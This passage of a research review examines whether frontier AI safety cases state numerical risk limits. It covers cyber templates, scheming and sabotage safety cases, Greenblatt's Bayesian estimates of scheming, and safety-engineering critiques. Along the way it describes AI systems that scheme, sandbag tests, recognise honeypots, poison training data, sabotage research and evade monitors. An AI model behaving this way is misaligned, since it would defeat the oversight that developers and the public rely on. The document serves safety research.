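### An estimate is harder to supply than a limit

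Goemans and colleagues had good grounds for saying that nobody could estimate these risks reliably. *Certified Safe* (August 2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, took the same view of most AI risks, especially large-scale future harms. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (June 2025) still listed methods for quantitative risk assessment of AI as an open area of research. A deeper difficulty is that an analyst can only put a probability on an event that someone has thought of, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can list all the relevant events for frontier AI.

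Their point is weaker for cyberattacks than for most other AI risks, though. Caputo and colleagues single out cybersecurity as a domain where numerical estimates may work. Attacks happened long before AI, so there is a baseline, and existing reporting systems will record many of the new attacks. Minor harms should also appear before major ones, because attackers will exploit easy weaknesses in poorly defended systems first. Goemans and colleagues chose cyber partly because the field is relatively mature. But their example concerns critical infrastructure, where successful attacks with severe effects are rare, and an analyst can learn only a little about those from ordinary cybercrime.

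So it was reasonable in 2024 to leave out the estimate. But setting a limit doesn't depend on measurement in the same way. Somebody can decide that a 0.1% yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack is too high without knowing whether any particular system exceeds it. Ziosi and colleagues place setting criteria in the planning stage of risk management, before anyone analyses the risk.

Goemans and colleagues could have written something like: "The system must not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack causing $1 billion of damage by more than 0.1 percentage points. We cannot estimate that chance reliably, so we use the apprentice line as a stand-in, assuming that few non-experts attempt such attacks." This wording doesn't require anyone to calculate more than the original did, but it would let readers argue that the limit is too lax or that the assumption about the number of attackers is wrong.

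A company that releases a model has accepted some amount of risk, whether or not it has written the amount down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes this point about one developer, whose framework referred to "severe harm" without defining it and to bringing risks to an "acceptable" level. The paper gave the developer 3% for defining its risk tolerance. It acknowledges that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing, but says the company should still state the tolerance it currently uses, since companies "nonetheless will operate with one".

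There are three serious objections to stating a numerical limit that nobody can check. Readers may take it for a guarantee, though a sentence admitting that there is no estimate would mostly prevent this. The number may be arbitrary, as Buhl and colleagues' unexplained one in ten million seems to be, but that is a reason to justify it, and an unexplained "acceptable" is no less arbitrary. Most seriously, a company may work backwards from the number to a convenient estimate. But a company can also work backwards from the apprentice threshold, and Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators may be tempted to choose tasks at which the system does badly.

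The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published safety goals for power plants while it was still working out how to use them. It proposed the goals in February 1982, issued a policy statement and began a two-year evaluation in March 1983, and adopted the final version in August 1986. Analysts had first applied probabilistic risk assessment to nuclear plants only in 1975, and the NRC proposed its goals while the results were still very uncertain. The analogy with frontier AI is imperfect, because the nuclear industry had a substantial operating record by then and frontier AI has nothing like it.

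### False precision

If Goemans and colleagues are right that a probability estimate would look more rigorous than it is, a company that could produce one might still do better to leave it out of its safety case. For example, a developer might convert a score of 12 out of 40 on a hacking test into a risk of 0.03% a year. The score is exact, but most of the conversion is guesswork, and readers may assume that both numbers are equally solid.

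*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Participants who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information, whereas critics of numerical estimates had feared that they would make decision-makers too bold.

But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, expressing their estimates as numbers increased their overconfidence, particularly among those who were worst at the task. If the same is true of AI developers, which nobody has shown, the danger lies mainly with the people who write a safety case rather than the board that reads it. Friedman and colleagues think training may correct the bias.

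Stating the threshold without a number doesn't remove the uncertainty. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants in the 1980s and found large uncertainties in it. It said the method didn't cause these uncertainties and that they weren't unique to it. Nobody knows how many people would try to attack a power grid, and this affects the cyber template's claim of "no unacceptable cyber risk" as much as it would affect a percentage, though the uncertainty is harder to see in words.

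Numbers don't make an analysis more accurate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), which favours quantitative models, acknowledges that they are only as valid as their assumptions. The main advantage of numbers may be that people can argue about them. Two experts may both call a risk "acceptable" without realising that their estimates of it differ by a factor of a thousand. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives specific estimates despite significant uncertainty, to help experts pinpoint where they disagree.

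An analyst who worries about false precision can also give a range. Suppose the best available estimate puts the yearly chance of a severe attack between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. That range is very wide by engineering standards, but it is enough to show that the system passes if the limit is 1 in 10 and fails if the limit is 1 in 10 million. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, the developer can't yet show that the system passes. Caputo and colleagues recommend a similar approach, with safety buffers that grow with the measurement error and the severity of the risk.

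The experts in Schuett's survey agreed only moderately (0.62) that thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers. About a third neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share of neutral answers for any statement.

### Benefits and the missing decision

The argument from benefits does concern the limit, since it would be odd to hold a system that cures diseases to the same limit as one that writes advertisements. Goemans and colleagues were right not to decide by themselves how much risk the benefits justify.

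Their method, however, "presumes an external determination of acceptable risk that already accounts for benefits". In November 2024 they had no such determination to cite, and who should make it is still disputed. This presumption is harmless if the template leaves a visible blank for the determination. Koessler and colleagues' cybercrime example names the type of harm and the form of the limit, and leaves the amounts blank for someone with more authority to fill in. A template could copy it as it stands. With the word "unacceptable" in place of the amounts, a developer can complete the whole template without noticing that nobody has decided how much risk is acceptable.

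It may also be unwise to wait for a limit that already accounts for benefits. Caputo and colleagues think benefits should eventually count, but they expect benefits to be even harder to measure than risks. It's difficult to isolate a particular model's contribution to economic growth or the chance that it will help cure cancer. Even with both figures, it's unclear how to weigh extra growth against deaths in a terrorist attack. They therefore suggest focusing on harm until the risk thresholds are clear, then comparing risks with benefits. A regulator following this approach would first set a provisional limit on harm and might later relax it for an especially useful system.

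### Binary claims

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in their template. It treats every claim as either true or false, so a claim counts as 100% true once a developer has supported it. In practice, developers would be more confident in some claims than in others. Goemans and colleagues suggest that assigning probabilities to the claims and carrying them up through the tree might make the safety case more accurate and show how much assurance it provides. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tried this and found that overall confidence could easily be very low.

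These probabilities would measure confidence in the argument, so a developer who added them would still not have stated the limit or the probability of an attack.

### Ten acceptable risks

The lack of a numerical limit matters most when a board has to combine several safety cases. The template covers one domain, and Goemans and colleagues intend it to become part of a larger case for the whole system. The larger case depends on the assumption that acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable total, which they expect developers to support mainly with assessments by third parties, including governments.

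Suppose that a developer divides the risk from its system into ten domains, and that a reviewer accepts each one because the yearly chance of a catastrophe is no more than 0.1%. If the domains are independent and each is right at the limit, the chance that at least one produces a catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^10 ≈ 0.00996,

or about 1% a year. Someone who accepted 0.1% ten times has accepted roughly ten times as much as they may have thought. To keep the total at 0.1%, the developer would have to hold each domain to about 0.01%.

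Independence is a simplification. If the domains overlapped completely, so that a single failure caused all ten catastrophes, the yearly chance of any catastrophe would stay at 0.1%, although the result would be much worse. If no two catastrophes ever happened in the same year, the total would be exactly 1%. The combined chance is therefore between 0.1% and 1%, depending on how the risks are related.

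The same problem arises within the cyber branch. Attackers in six of the seven tiers could move up a tier, and the template mentions at least three methods (exploiting vulnerabilities, tailored phishing and writing malware) and two broad kinds of target (critical infrastructure and everything else). That makes at least 36 combinations. If a developer accepted a 0.1% annual risk for each of 36 combinations, and the risks were independent, the total for cyber alone would be about 3.5% a year. The total also depends on how finely the developer divides the problem, because a 1% risk that exceeds the 0.1% threshold can pass if it is split into ten risks of 0.1%.

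Koessler and colleagues conclude that narrower categories of risk need stricter thresholds. Their example is the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules for rocket launches, which limit expected casualties to 30 per million launches for each of three hazards. The three limits add up to 90 per million, close to an overall limit of 1 in 10,000 (100 per million). The experts in the survey wanted different thresholds for different types of harm (1.22) and opposed a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67). Their view is compatible with the launch example as long as somebody also tracks the total.

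If risks were expressed as numbers, a regulator could set an overall limit and let the developer divide it unevenly across domains, perhaps giving most of it to the one where safeguards are most expensive. A regulator can't do this with ten safety cases that each conclude "no unacceptable risk", because those conclusions can't be added together.

The problem gets worse if the judgement of what is acceptable already takes benefits into account, as Goemans and colleagues presume. The same benefits may then justify the cyber risk in one safety case, the biological risk in the next, and so on through all ten, although society gets them only once and bears all ten risks. Caputo and colleagues add that society also bears the risks from every company at the same time. If ten companies each released one such system, with ten independent domains at 0.1%, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe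 would be about 9.5%.

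## Sketches about scheming and alignment and one critic's numerical test

The cyber template deals with people who use an AI system to do harm, whereas scheming means that the system itself covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Ability tests are less useful here because a scheming system could fail them on purpose. Three groups have sketched how a developer might argue that a system isn't scheming, or that little harm would follow if it were. None of them explains how much risk would be acceptable. A critic of safety cases has proposed a limit and a starting probability, from which one can calculate how strong the evidence would have to be.

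### One number out of three

In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) count a system as scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. Their definition is broader than some because it covers a system that adopts a hidden goal after release as well as one that deceives its developers during training.

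In their worked example, a company wants to use an AI agent for a year to prepare training data for other models. The top-level claim is that deploying the agent poses no "unacceptable risk within its 1 year lifetime". Unlike the cyber template, this claim specifies a period, but it sets no limit on the risk. To support the claim, the developer lists the ways the agent could do harm, shows that each risk is acceptable, and infers that the total is acceptable too. As with the cyber template, that inference can fail when the list is long.

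Balesni and colleagues give seven examples of unacceptable outcomes, ranging from an AI that develops or spreads a pathogen to one that significantly delays AI safety research. A probability limit strict enough for the first would be far too strict for the second, and the paper gives no rule for distinguishing between them.

The paper does contain a formula for the probability of harm:

P(scheming AI causes unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme).

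Balesni and colleagues offer this as a way to organise the reasoning. They don't think a safety case has to end in a number, and they expect current methods would produce badly calibrated estimates. The cyber template raises the same concern about false precision. One co-author, Alexander Meinke, worked on quantitative methods that the group left out of the final version.

The worked example supplies only the last of the three probabilities. The agent does well on tests of the reasoning that scheming requires, so the developer has to treat the first probability as close to 1. For the last one, the developer considers an agent that tries to poison the training data, for instance by inserting the address of its own cryptocurrency wallet so that a partner's invoicing software sends it money. In the imagined results, automated monitoring misses 1% of attacks, human reviewers miss 0.5% of the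 rest, and half of the missed attacks fail because the agent makes mistakes. The chance of a successful attack is then

(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005) × 0.5 ≈ 0.75%.

A judge in the example decides, without explanation, that 0.75% is acceptable. That is 7.5 times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues had used as an example eight months earlier, although Clymer co-wrote both papers. But 0.75% is the chance of success if the agent attacks, so the overall chance would be below 0.1% if the agent had less than about a 13% chance of attacking. The harms also differ, since misdirecting invoice payments is much less serious than causing thousands of deaths. Balesni and colleagues use the attack to represent covert long-term plans in general, so it's unclear which harm the 0.75% is supposed to be acceptable for.

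The middle probability, that an agent able to scheme will do so, is the hardest to estimate. The developer in the example runs the agent through 1,000 honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, and the agent acts safely in 99.9% of them. The safety case then gives the rate of misaligned behaviour as "at most 0.1%". But 0.1% is the observed rate, from one failure in 1,000, and the 95% upper bound is about 0.47%.

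The failure rate on tests also differs from the probability that the agent is a schemer, because a schemer that recognised nearly all the honeypots as fake would score 99.9% too. Balesni and colleagues propose checking the model's internal activity for signs that it is faking, but they consider the science too immature for alignment to be a core safety argument. They also report that there is no scientific consensus on what evidence would validate the assumptions behind any of their arguments.

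### An error rate without a value

An alignment safety case is an argument that a system will not take egregiously harmful actions on its own, even though it could. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an agent that does AI research inside a company and is slightly better at it than people are. The developer trains the agent by having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human or simulated human judge, in the hope that honesty is the winning strategy. The claim is that the agent is "sufficiently honest that it will not cause unacceptable outcomes", where honesty means giving correct answers.

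The sketch lists three kinds of unacceptable outcome (false research results, malicious code and the agent's escape from its datacentre) and develops its argument only for the first. It allows the agent some mistakes. In its argument, training brings the error rate down to at most ε′, continued training during use keeps it below a slightly higher rate ε, and an agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. Buhl and colleagues do not give ε a value.

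The safe value of ε depends on how many actions the agent takes and on Z, the number of bad actions it needs to sabotage a piece of research. For example, suppose an agent performs 10,000 actions in each 12-hour run and needs 20 bad ones for sabotage. If ε is 0.1%, the agent takes ten bad actions per run on average. If bad actions are independent, about 0.35% of runs would contain 20 or more, and at two runs a day the chance of at least one such run in a year would be about 92%. Halving ε to 0.05% lowers the yearly chance to about 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000.

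Those figures are invented, except for the 12-hour run, which is the sketch's example. They also make the agent look safer than a schemer would be, because they assume that errors occur at random. Buhl and colleagues allow for this by assuming that every error is as harmful as possible, and they rely on resetting the datacentre so that errors can't accumulate from one run to the next. They also list the definition of an "action" as an open question. Until somebody answers it, a developer couldn't measure ε even if the sketch gave a value for it.

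Buhl and colleagues mention a version of the claim that replaces "unacceptable" with an amount of lost value. Compared with a perfectly aligned system, the loss would be at most of the order of

ρk√T + ρε′T,

where T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that any one decision can cost, and k is the delay before the developer retrains the system. The second part grows in proportion to T. At a fixed error rate, the possible loss therefore keeps growing for as long as the company uses the agent, so a limit on it would need a period as well as an amount.

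They state their claims as true or false for simplicity, but say that a real safety case should preferably give probabilities, for example by using a range of values for ε and Z. They leave two of the boxes for evidence blank and conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". Some of these gaps are deliberate. The alignment team at UK AISI plans to write sketches that make top-level claims about honesty and leave gaps for later research to fill.

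### More than a handful of times

Roger Grosse of Anthropic wrote *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* in 2024. ASL-4, or AI Safety Level 4, is the company's label for models that could, for example, enable catastrophic misuse or replicate on their own. The sketches address the risk of sabotage, in which such a model deliberately undermines the tests and monitoring meant to keep it safe. Each sketch covers part of a safety case. One relies on looking for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity, another on limiting the harm a malign model could do, and the last on trying to show that training didn't reward deception.

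The first of these has a rule that works like a tolerated rate. If internal features linked to harmful intent become active "more than a handful of times in deployment", the company withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, a co-author of the scheming paper, pointed out that such features must rarely be active during harmless work, and asked how anyone would find them. If a handful is five, the rule also allows five activations whether the model produces a million outputs or a billion. It doesn't connect any number of activations to a probability of harm.

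Grosse presents the sketches as hypothetical examples, says that none of them "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk", and thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible.

Anthropic later attempted the exercise on models it had already released. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that these models' misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". This conclusion is also in words rather than numbers, but it leaves room for some risk. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and covered nine pathways to catastrophe in 60 pages. Bowman found that the usual three arguments, that a model can't do harm,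 doesn't want to, or couldn't get away with it, were inadequate for current models. The scheming paper uses the same three arguments. Working with real deployments also exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

### A limit of 0.25%

Greenblatt (2025), in *How will we update about scheming?*, put the chance of scheming at about 25% for the first AIs able to make top human experts obsolete. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on scheming at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the word for misaligned, power-seeking AIs that plot against their creators. His definition is narrower than Balesni and colleagues', so his estimate might be higher under theirs.

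Soon afterwards, Greenblatt argued that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if such AIs arrive within four years, putting the chance at less than 20%. Greenblatt suggested that "high assurance" should require the total existential risk from a company over its lifetime to be below 0.25%.

Greenblatt gives reasons for this limit, whereas the 2024 paper by Buhl, Sett and colleagues gives none for its figure of one in ten million. Greenblatt guesses that at 0.25%, going ahead without further delay would be roughly acceptable on typical moral views. Delay could mean more deaths, because about 0.7% of the world's population dies each year and advanced AI might save some of those people. Greenblatt weighs this against premature deaths, the loss of human control over the future, and disruptive change. Greenblatt also has some sympathy for a limit of 1%, but would ideally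 have the whole industry share a single budget of about 0.25%, with companies trading parts of it like pollution permits.

Spread evenly over ten years, Greenblatt's 0.25% limit is 0.025% a year. That is 2,500 times higher than the limit of one in ten million a year for 1,000 deaths, even though Greenblatt's limit is for existential catastrophe.

Greenblatt thinks a high-assurance case would require a company to address scheming and to protect its model from theft by the most capable states. He expects no company to achieve that level of security within four years.

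### The odds form of Bayes' rule

To combine a starting probability with new evidence, it helps to use odds. The odds of scheming are the probability that a system is scheming divided by the probability that it isn't, so a 3% chance is odds of 3 to 97. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

odds after evidence = odds before × P(evidence | scheming) / P(evidence | not scheming).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Evidence favours safety 13 to 1 if it is 13 times as likely to appear when the system is not scheming as when it is.

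Greenblatt imagines an optimistic situation in which the design of the AI, its behaviour, and experiments on deliberately misaligned models all point away from scheming. In that case Greenblatt would lower the estimate to around 3%, but thinks there is only about a 15% chance that the evidence will turn out so well. Going from 25% to 3% means going from odds of 1 to 3 to odds of 3 to 97, which takes evidence of about 11 to 1. The safety case would then need a further 13 to 1:

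3/97 × 1/13 = 3/1,261.

Converted to a probability, that is 3/1,264, or about 0.24%, just under the 0.25% limit. The smallest ratio that would meet the limit is about 12.3 to 1. From a starting probability of 25%, the evidence as a whole has to favour safety by about 133 to 1.

Such evidence is hard to get, because a schemer tries to look safe. If harmless systems always pass a test and schemers pass it half the time, a pass favors harmlessness by only 2 to 1. A ratio of 13 to 1 requires a test that catches 12 out of 13 schemers. Running more tests of the same kind may not help, since a schemer that recognizes one will probably recognize the others. Passing 1,000 honeypots may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than passing a few.

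Greenblatt would also accept an argument that the company could stop a scheming AI from causing a catastrophe. Strictly, such an argument changes the harm from scheming rather than its probability, so the developer should divide 3% by 13, which gives 0.23%. At such low probabilities the two methods give nearly the same answer.

Greenblatt thinks even a tenfold reduction from such safeguards would be difficult. He puts the chance that it is infeasible for a company that has to stay competitive at perhaps 40%, and the chance that a fourfold reduction is infeasible at about 25%. He thinks breakthroughs that would bring an independent 10-fold or 20-fold reduction are unlikely in the time available, and that completely reverse-engineering a model is very unlikely. In a discussion of the Anthropic sketches, another researcher was somewhat more hopeful about looking inside models. This researcher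 would be about 80% confident of catching any particular attempt at betrayal if a feature were found that was necessary for betrayal in every one of a diverse and realistic set of misaligned test models, and if the search had barely been tuned on those models. That would cut the risk more than fivefold, provided the company then shut the system down.

The table combines each strength of evidence with Greenblatt's two probabilities.

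| Further evidence for safety | Chance left, starting from 25% | Chance left, starting from 3% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 3% |
| 4 to 1 | 7.7% | 0.77% |
| 5 to 1 | 6.3% | 0.61% |
| 10 to 1 | 3.2% | 0.31% |
| 13 to 1 | 2.5% | 0.24% |
| 20 to 1 | 1.6% | 0.15% |

Only the last two figures in the right-hand column are below 0.25%. The tenfold reduction that Greenblatt already considers doubtful would leave 0.31%.

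Greenblatt's example is slightly too lenient. The 0.25% budget is supposed to cover every risk, including theft of the model, seizure of power by people inside the company, and every other dangerous system the company builds. If scheming by one system uses 0.24%, only 0.01% is left for the rest. Giving scheming half the budget would raise the required evidence from about 12 to 1 to about 25 to 1.

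The calculation also treats every case of successful scheming as an existential catastrophe. That is pessimistic, and it partly offsets the leniency.

Balesni and colleagues imagine safeguards that hold the attack success rate to 0.75%, a 133-fold reduction. That is more than ten times as large as a reduction Greenblatt thinks may be out of reach, though their agent is much weaker than the AIs Greenblatt has in mind and the figure covers one kind of attack. Multiplying 0.75% by a 25% chance of scheming gives 0.19%, which would meet the limit without any evidence that the agent is honest.

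### Other people's priors

These are one person's numbers, and Greenblatt acknowledges that estimates of scheming will depend heavily on the probability people start with. Greenblatt thinks other respected researchers hold roughly similar views but might be two to four times more optimistic, and doubts that even they would expect to confidently rule out scheming.

If "two to four times" means a starting chance of 12.5% or 6.25%, the same favourable evidence of 11 to 1 would lower it to about 1.3% or 0.6%. Both are still above 0.25%, so Greenblatt is right that the optimists would need more evidence, but they would need much less of it, about 5 to 1 in the first case and 2.5 to 1 in the second. Greenblatt thinks safeguards could probably reduce the risk fourfold, which would be enough for the most optimistic of them. Someone who started at 50% would need a further 37 to 1.

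Changing the limit has as much effect as changing the prior. With a limit of 1%, which Greenblatt finds defensible, the further evidence required falls from 12:1 to about 3:1. With a limit of 5%, the favourable evidence alone would be enough as far as scheming is concerned. Two companies with identical test results could reach opposite conclusions if one set a limit of 0.25% and the other 1%.

Evidence since then has not settled the starting probability. In an online discussion in 2026, one participant said that careful researchers admit they had expected AIs as capable as today's to be more misaligned than they are. Another partly agreed but thought this should not change anyone's view by much. People also interpret the same experiments differently. One researcher lowered their estimate of how likely scheming is after hearing of no scheming in ordinary training. Someone replied that a model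 had reasoned openly about how to obtain reward in the same exercises its developer would have used for alignment training.

Nobody in these exchanges gave the evidence a likelihood ratio, so it can't go into the formula. It would need some discounting anyway, because it concerns existing models, while Greenblatt's 25% is about future models that surpass top experts. Good behaviour in a weaker model is reassuring about a stronger one only if the two would scheme for similar reasons.

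### Whether to prioritise safety cases

Greenblatt also doubts that more work on safety cases is the best use of effort. A company that couldn't make the case would probably carry on anyway, since pausing for several years would ruin its competitive position. Greenblatt thinks a company more responsible than its rivals often shouldn't pause, because it can use its AIs to reduce the risk from the others. A test is of little use if a bad result wouldn't change anyone's decision, and Greenblatt would rather researchers produced evidence of danger that outsiders can understand. Trying to write a safety case may also bias researchers, because their job becomes arguing that a model is safe.

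Companies' public commitments allow this. When Greenblatt wrote, Anthropic's policy referred to keeping risks below acceptable levels but did not clearly commit the company to high-assurance cases. The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends measures the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low", a standard that is no easier to check against a number.

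In 2026 Joshua Clymer and an anonymous expert answered questions by email about whether the field should prioritise safety cases. Clymer thinks companies can already give high assurance against some misuse, such as help with biological weapons. Clymer doesn't expect high assurance against extinction-level threats from vastly superhuman AI for at least five years, which is close to Greenblatt's view.

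But Clymer believes developers could become more than 90% confident that superintelligence is safe, and perhaps more than 95% with a couple of years of careful research. The argument starts with an AI that people have good reason to trust on a limited range of tasks, including building and vouching for a somewhat more capable AI. That AI does the same for its successor, and so on up to superintelligence. Clymer accepts that this would give less assurance than superintelligence warrants. If the remaining doubt of 5% to 10% is about whether the system will cause an existential catastrophe, it is 20 to 40 times Greenblatt's limit.

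Greenblatt had already considered help from earlier AIs, and estimated that on optimistic assumptions they might add the equivalent of six years of safety research. Five of those years would come from AIs that speed up research tenfold. Those AIs would need their own safety cases, since a schemer among them could sabotage the work.

Clymer largely agrees with Greenblatt on priorities. Clymer values safety cases mainly because they make researchers think more clearly, and thinks publishing them is not worth the work. In the near term, Clymer would have companies report the risks they observe. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the scheming paper with Clymer, thinks researchers spend far too much time on situations in which companies are willing to sacrifice a lot for safety. The person who asked the questions ended up sceptical about devoting more effort to safety cases.

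The anonymous expert disagreed, and would probably make safety cases a large focus. The expert argued that because developers want to release AI that may be unsafe, they should have to explain why they think it is safe enough. The expert also noted that top-level claims are often yes-or-no statements, which should come with a level of confidence, though that level is hard to determine.

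## The safety engineers' critique of 2026

Greenblatt doubted that safety cases for frontier AI were worth the effort. Feakins and colleagues think they can be, but complain that AI researchers have borrowed the term from safety engineering but not much of its method. All three work at the University of York, and one of them, Ibrahim Habli, is also the first author of *The BIG Argument*. Their March 2026 paper covers what they call alignment safety cases, which include the cyber template, the scheming paper and Anthropic's three sketches.

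AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to industries that already use them, such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues reply that this only works if the researchers also adopt those industries' techniques, and that otherwise they are just presenting evidence at release and should call it something else. The point is fair, though Habli conceded a year earlier that those industries also lack robust evidence for the method.

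### The safety case comes last

In their account, safety engineers first define the system and its setting. They then identify hazards, assess, reduce and monitor the risks, set an acceptable level of risk, and keep a formal record. They present the results as an argument in the safety case, which they revise until the system is retired. Without that work, a safety case is only what the Nimrod inquiry called "paper safety".

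On this view, the sketches start too late, with what a developer can show about a finished model. An engineer would have decided how much risk to accept before the model was finished. Feakins and colleagues also criticize the sketches' diagrams and thin coverage of development, but those criticisms have less to do with acceptance criteria.

Feakins and colleagues also object to Clymer and colleagues' idea of turning guidelines into hard standards. They argue that such standards clash with the goal-setting regulation that safety cases come from. A numerical limit fits that kind of regulation well enough, since operators can still choose how to stay below it. A rule that a company must secure its model weights is closer to what Feakins and colleagues object to, because it prescribes the method.

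### How large a harm has to be

Feakins and colleagues define a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm. Neither definition depends on the size of the harm, but many AI authors, including Clymer and colleagues, consider only catastrophes.

The longer version of the critique tests this cut-off on goal misspecification, where a developer gives a system goals that differ from what people want. It asks whether this becomes a hazardous event only when it causes billions of dollars of damage, when somebody could foresee a certain number of deaths, or only if the system is superintelligent and scheming, and adds, "If so, who decides?"

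Buhl and colleagues' example limit has a cut-off, so it covers an event that kills 1,000 people but not one that kills 900. Safety engineers usually avoid this gap by setting limits for events of all sizes and making them stricter for larger events, as ICAO does in its example matrix.

Feakins and colleagues do not set an acceptable level of residual risk. They write that the affected parties, such as regulators, users and developers, have to decide how much they will tolerate. The final decision goes to a "risk owner", who can accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. They think AI companies already make this decision implicitly when they publish safety documents or release a model. But a company that profits from the release is a questionable judge of how much risk everyone else should tolerate, which is partly why Koessler and colleagues prefer regulators to decide.

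One of their examples shows how easily a risk owner can accept a risk without knowing its size. A developer wants to stop its model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It cannot remove all the relevant information from its training data, so it uses human feedback to train the model against harmful answers. It then adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about its safety rules before it answers. The risk owner may finally accept that training on human feedback makes the model more likely to flatter its users. Nobody in the example estimates how much weapons risk remains or decides how much would be too much.

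### What they concede about numbers

Feakins and colleagues write that the vast majority of these analyses are qualitative, but they don't call this a fault. They consider qualitative argument an accepted method among both safety engineers and AI researchers. They also expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI because it is unpredictable and highly uncertain. For example, they expect mathematical proofs of correctness to be difficult for large general-purpose neural networks. They want a risk assessment behind every safety case but accept a qualitative one, which puts them closer to Goemans and colleagues than their general tone suggests.

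The safety engineers discuss both 2024 papers that contain example limits, and quote one of them on the size of a catastrophe, but they don't mention the limits themselves, 0.1% and one in ten million. This is surprising because, of the papers on their list, these two come closest to their recommendation to set a level of risk first.

Feakins and colleagues cite a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, who used deliberative alignment to reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the remaining scheming may fall within the residual risk a developer accepts. By their definition, however, risk includes the severity of the harm, which a rate of scheming leaves out. If one scheming system in 100 causes a catastrophe, the risk is one hundredth of what it would be if all of them did.

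### Derived requirements and safety integrity levels

Feakins and colleagues count derived safety requirements among the most significant challenges for AI safety cases. A derived requirement is a specific demand on one part of a system that follows from an obligation on the whole. In other industries, regulations and standards set these obligations, but frontier AI has nothing comparable.

Greenblatt's figures illustrate how a requirement could be derived. If the limit for catastrophe from scheming were 0.25% and the chance of scheming were 25%, the safeguards would have to stop 99 out of 100 schemers. A developer could calculate this before building a monitor. In the scheming paper's example, however, the judge declares the result acceptable only after seeing it.

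Engineers have a ready-made scale for such requirements, called safety integrity levels (SILs), and Feakins and colleagues propose that AI developers have something equivalent. An assessor estimates the risk, works out how much a safeguard must reduce it, and picks the matching level. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels. For a safeguard that only acts occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, they are:

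| Level | Chance that the safeguard fails when needed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and the limit for an explosion is 1 in 50,000 a year. The shutdown system must then reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000, which calls for SIL 3. With a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, the factor would be 500 and SIL 2 would be enough. The assessor can't choose a level without knowing both the limit and how often the danger arises, and the AI sketches lack both.

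The car industry's approach to risk acceptance depends less on numbers. Under the standard ISO 26262, engineers rate how severe an injury could be, how often the driving situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid harm. A table converts the three ratings into a level from A to D. This may be the better model for AI, because a developer could use such a table without estimating a probability of harm. But the people who wrote the table had to decide how much protection each combination of ratings deserves. That decision serves as an acceptance criterion, and nobody has made it for frontier AI.

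Feakins and colleagues see a possible analogue to SILs in companies' own levels, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. The resemblance is loose, because a company's level depends mainly on what the model can do, whereas a SIL specifies how reliably a safeguard must work. To turn its level into a SIL, a company would have to write something like "the filter may fail for at most 1 in 2,000 people who seriously try to get help with a biological weapon".

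Even a target like that would be hard to apply, because a person whose request fails can rephrase it, whereas the pressure in a tank doesn't adapt to the shutdown system. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of getting past the filter, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 4.9% chance of succeeding at least once, nearly 100 times the target.

Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that engineers also have long-standing reservations about SILs, and cite *Software safety: where's the evidence?*, a 2001 paper by John McDermid, a co-author of *The BIG Argument*. Testing can rarely confirm the higher levels. For a system that works continuously, SIL 4 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, and by the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 34,000 years of failure-free operation. Software standards therefore prescribe development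 methods for each level, but critics doubt that following them achieves the required failure rate. The problem would be worse for AI developers, who have much less experience of which methods work.

### Their own case study

Feakins and colleagues end with their own safety argument, drawn in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to" catastrophic impact in its operational context. Curly brackets around the system, the impact and the context mark details for a developer to fill in. Their example of catastrophic impact is large-scale, irreversible physical damage from malicious use, or widespread loss of control.

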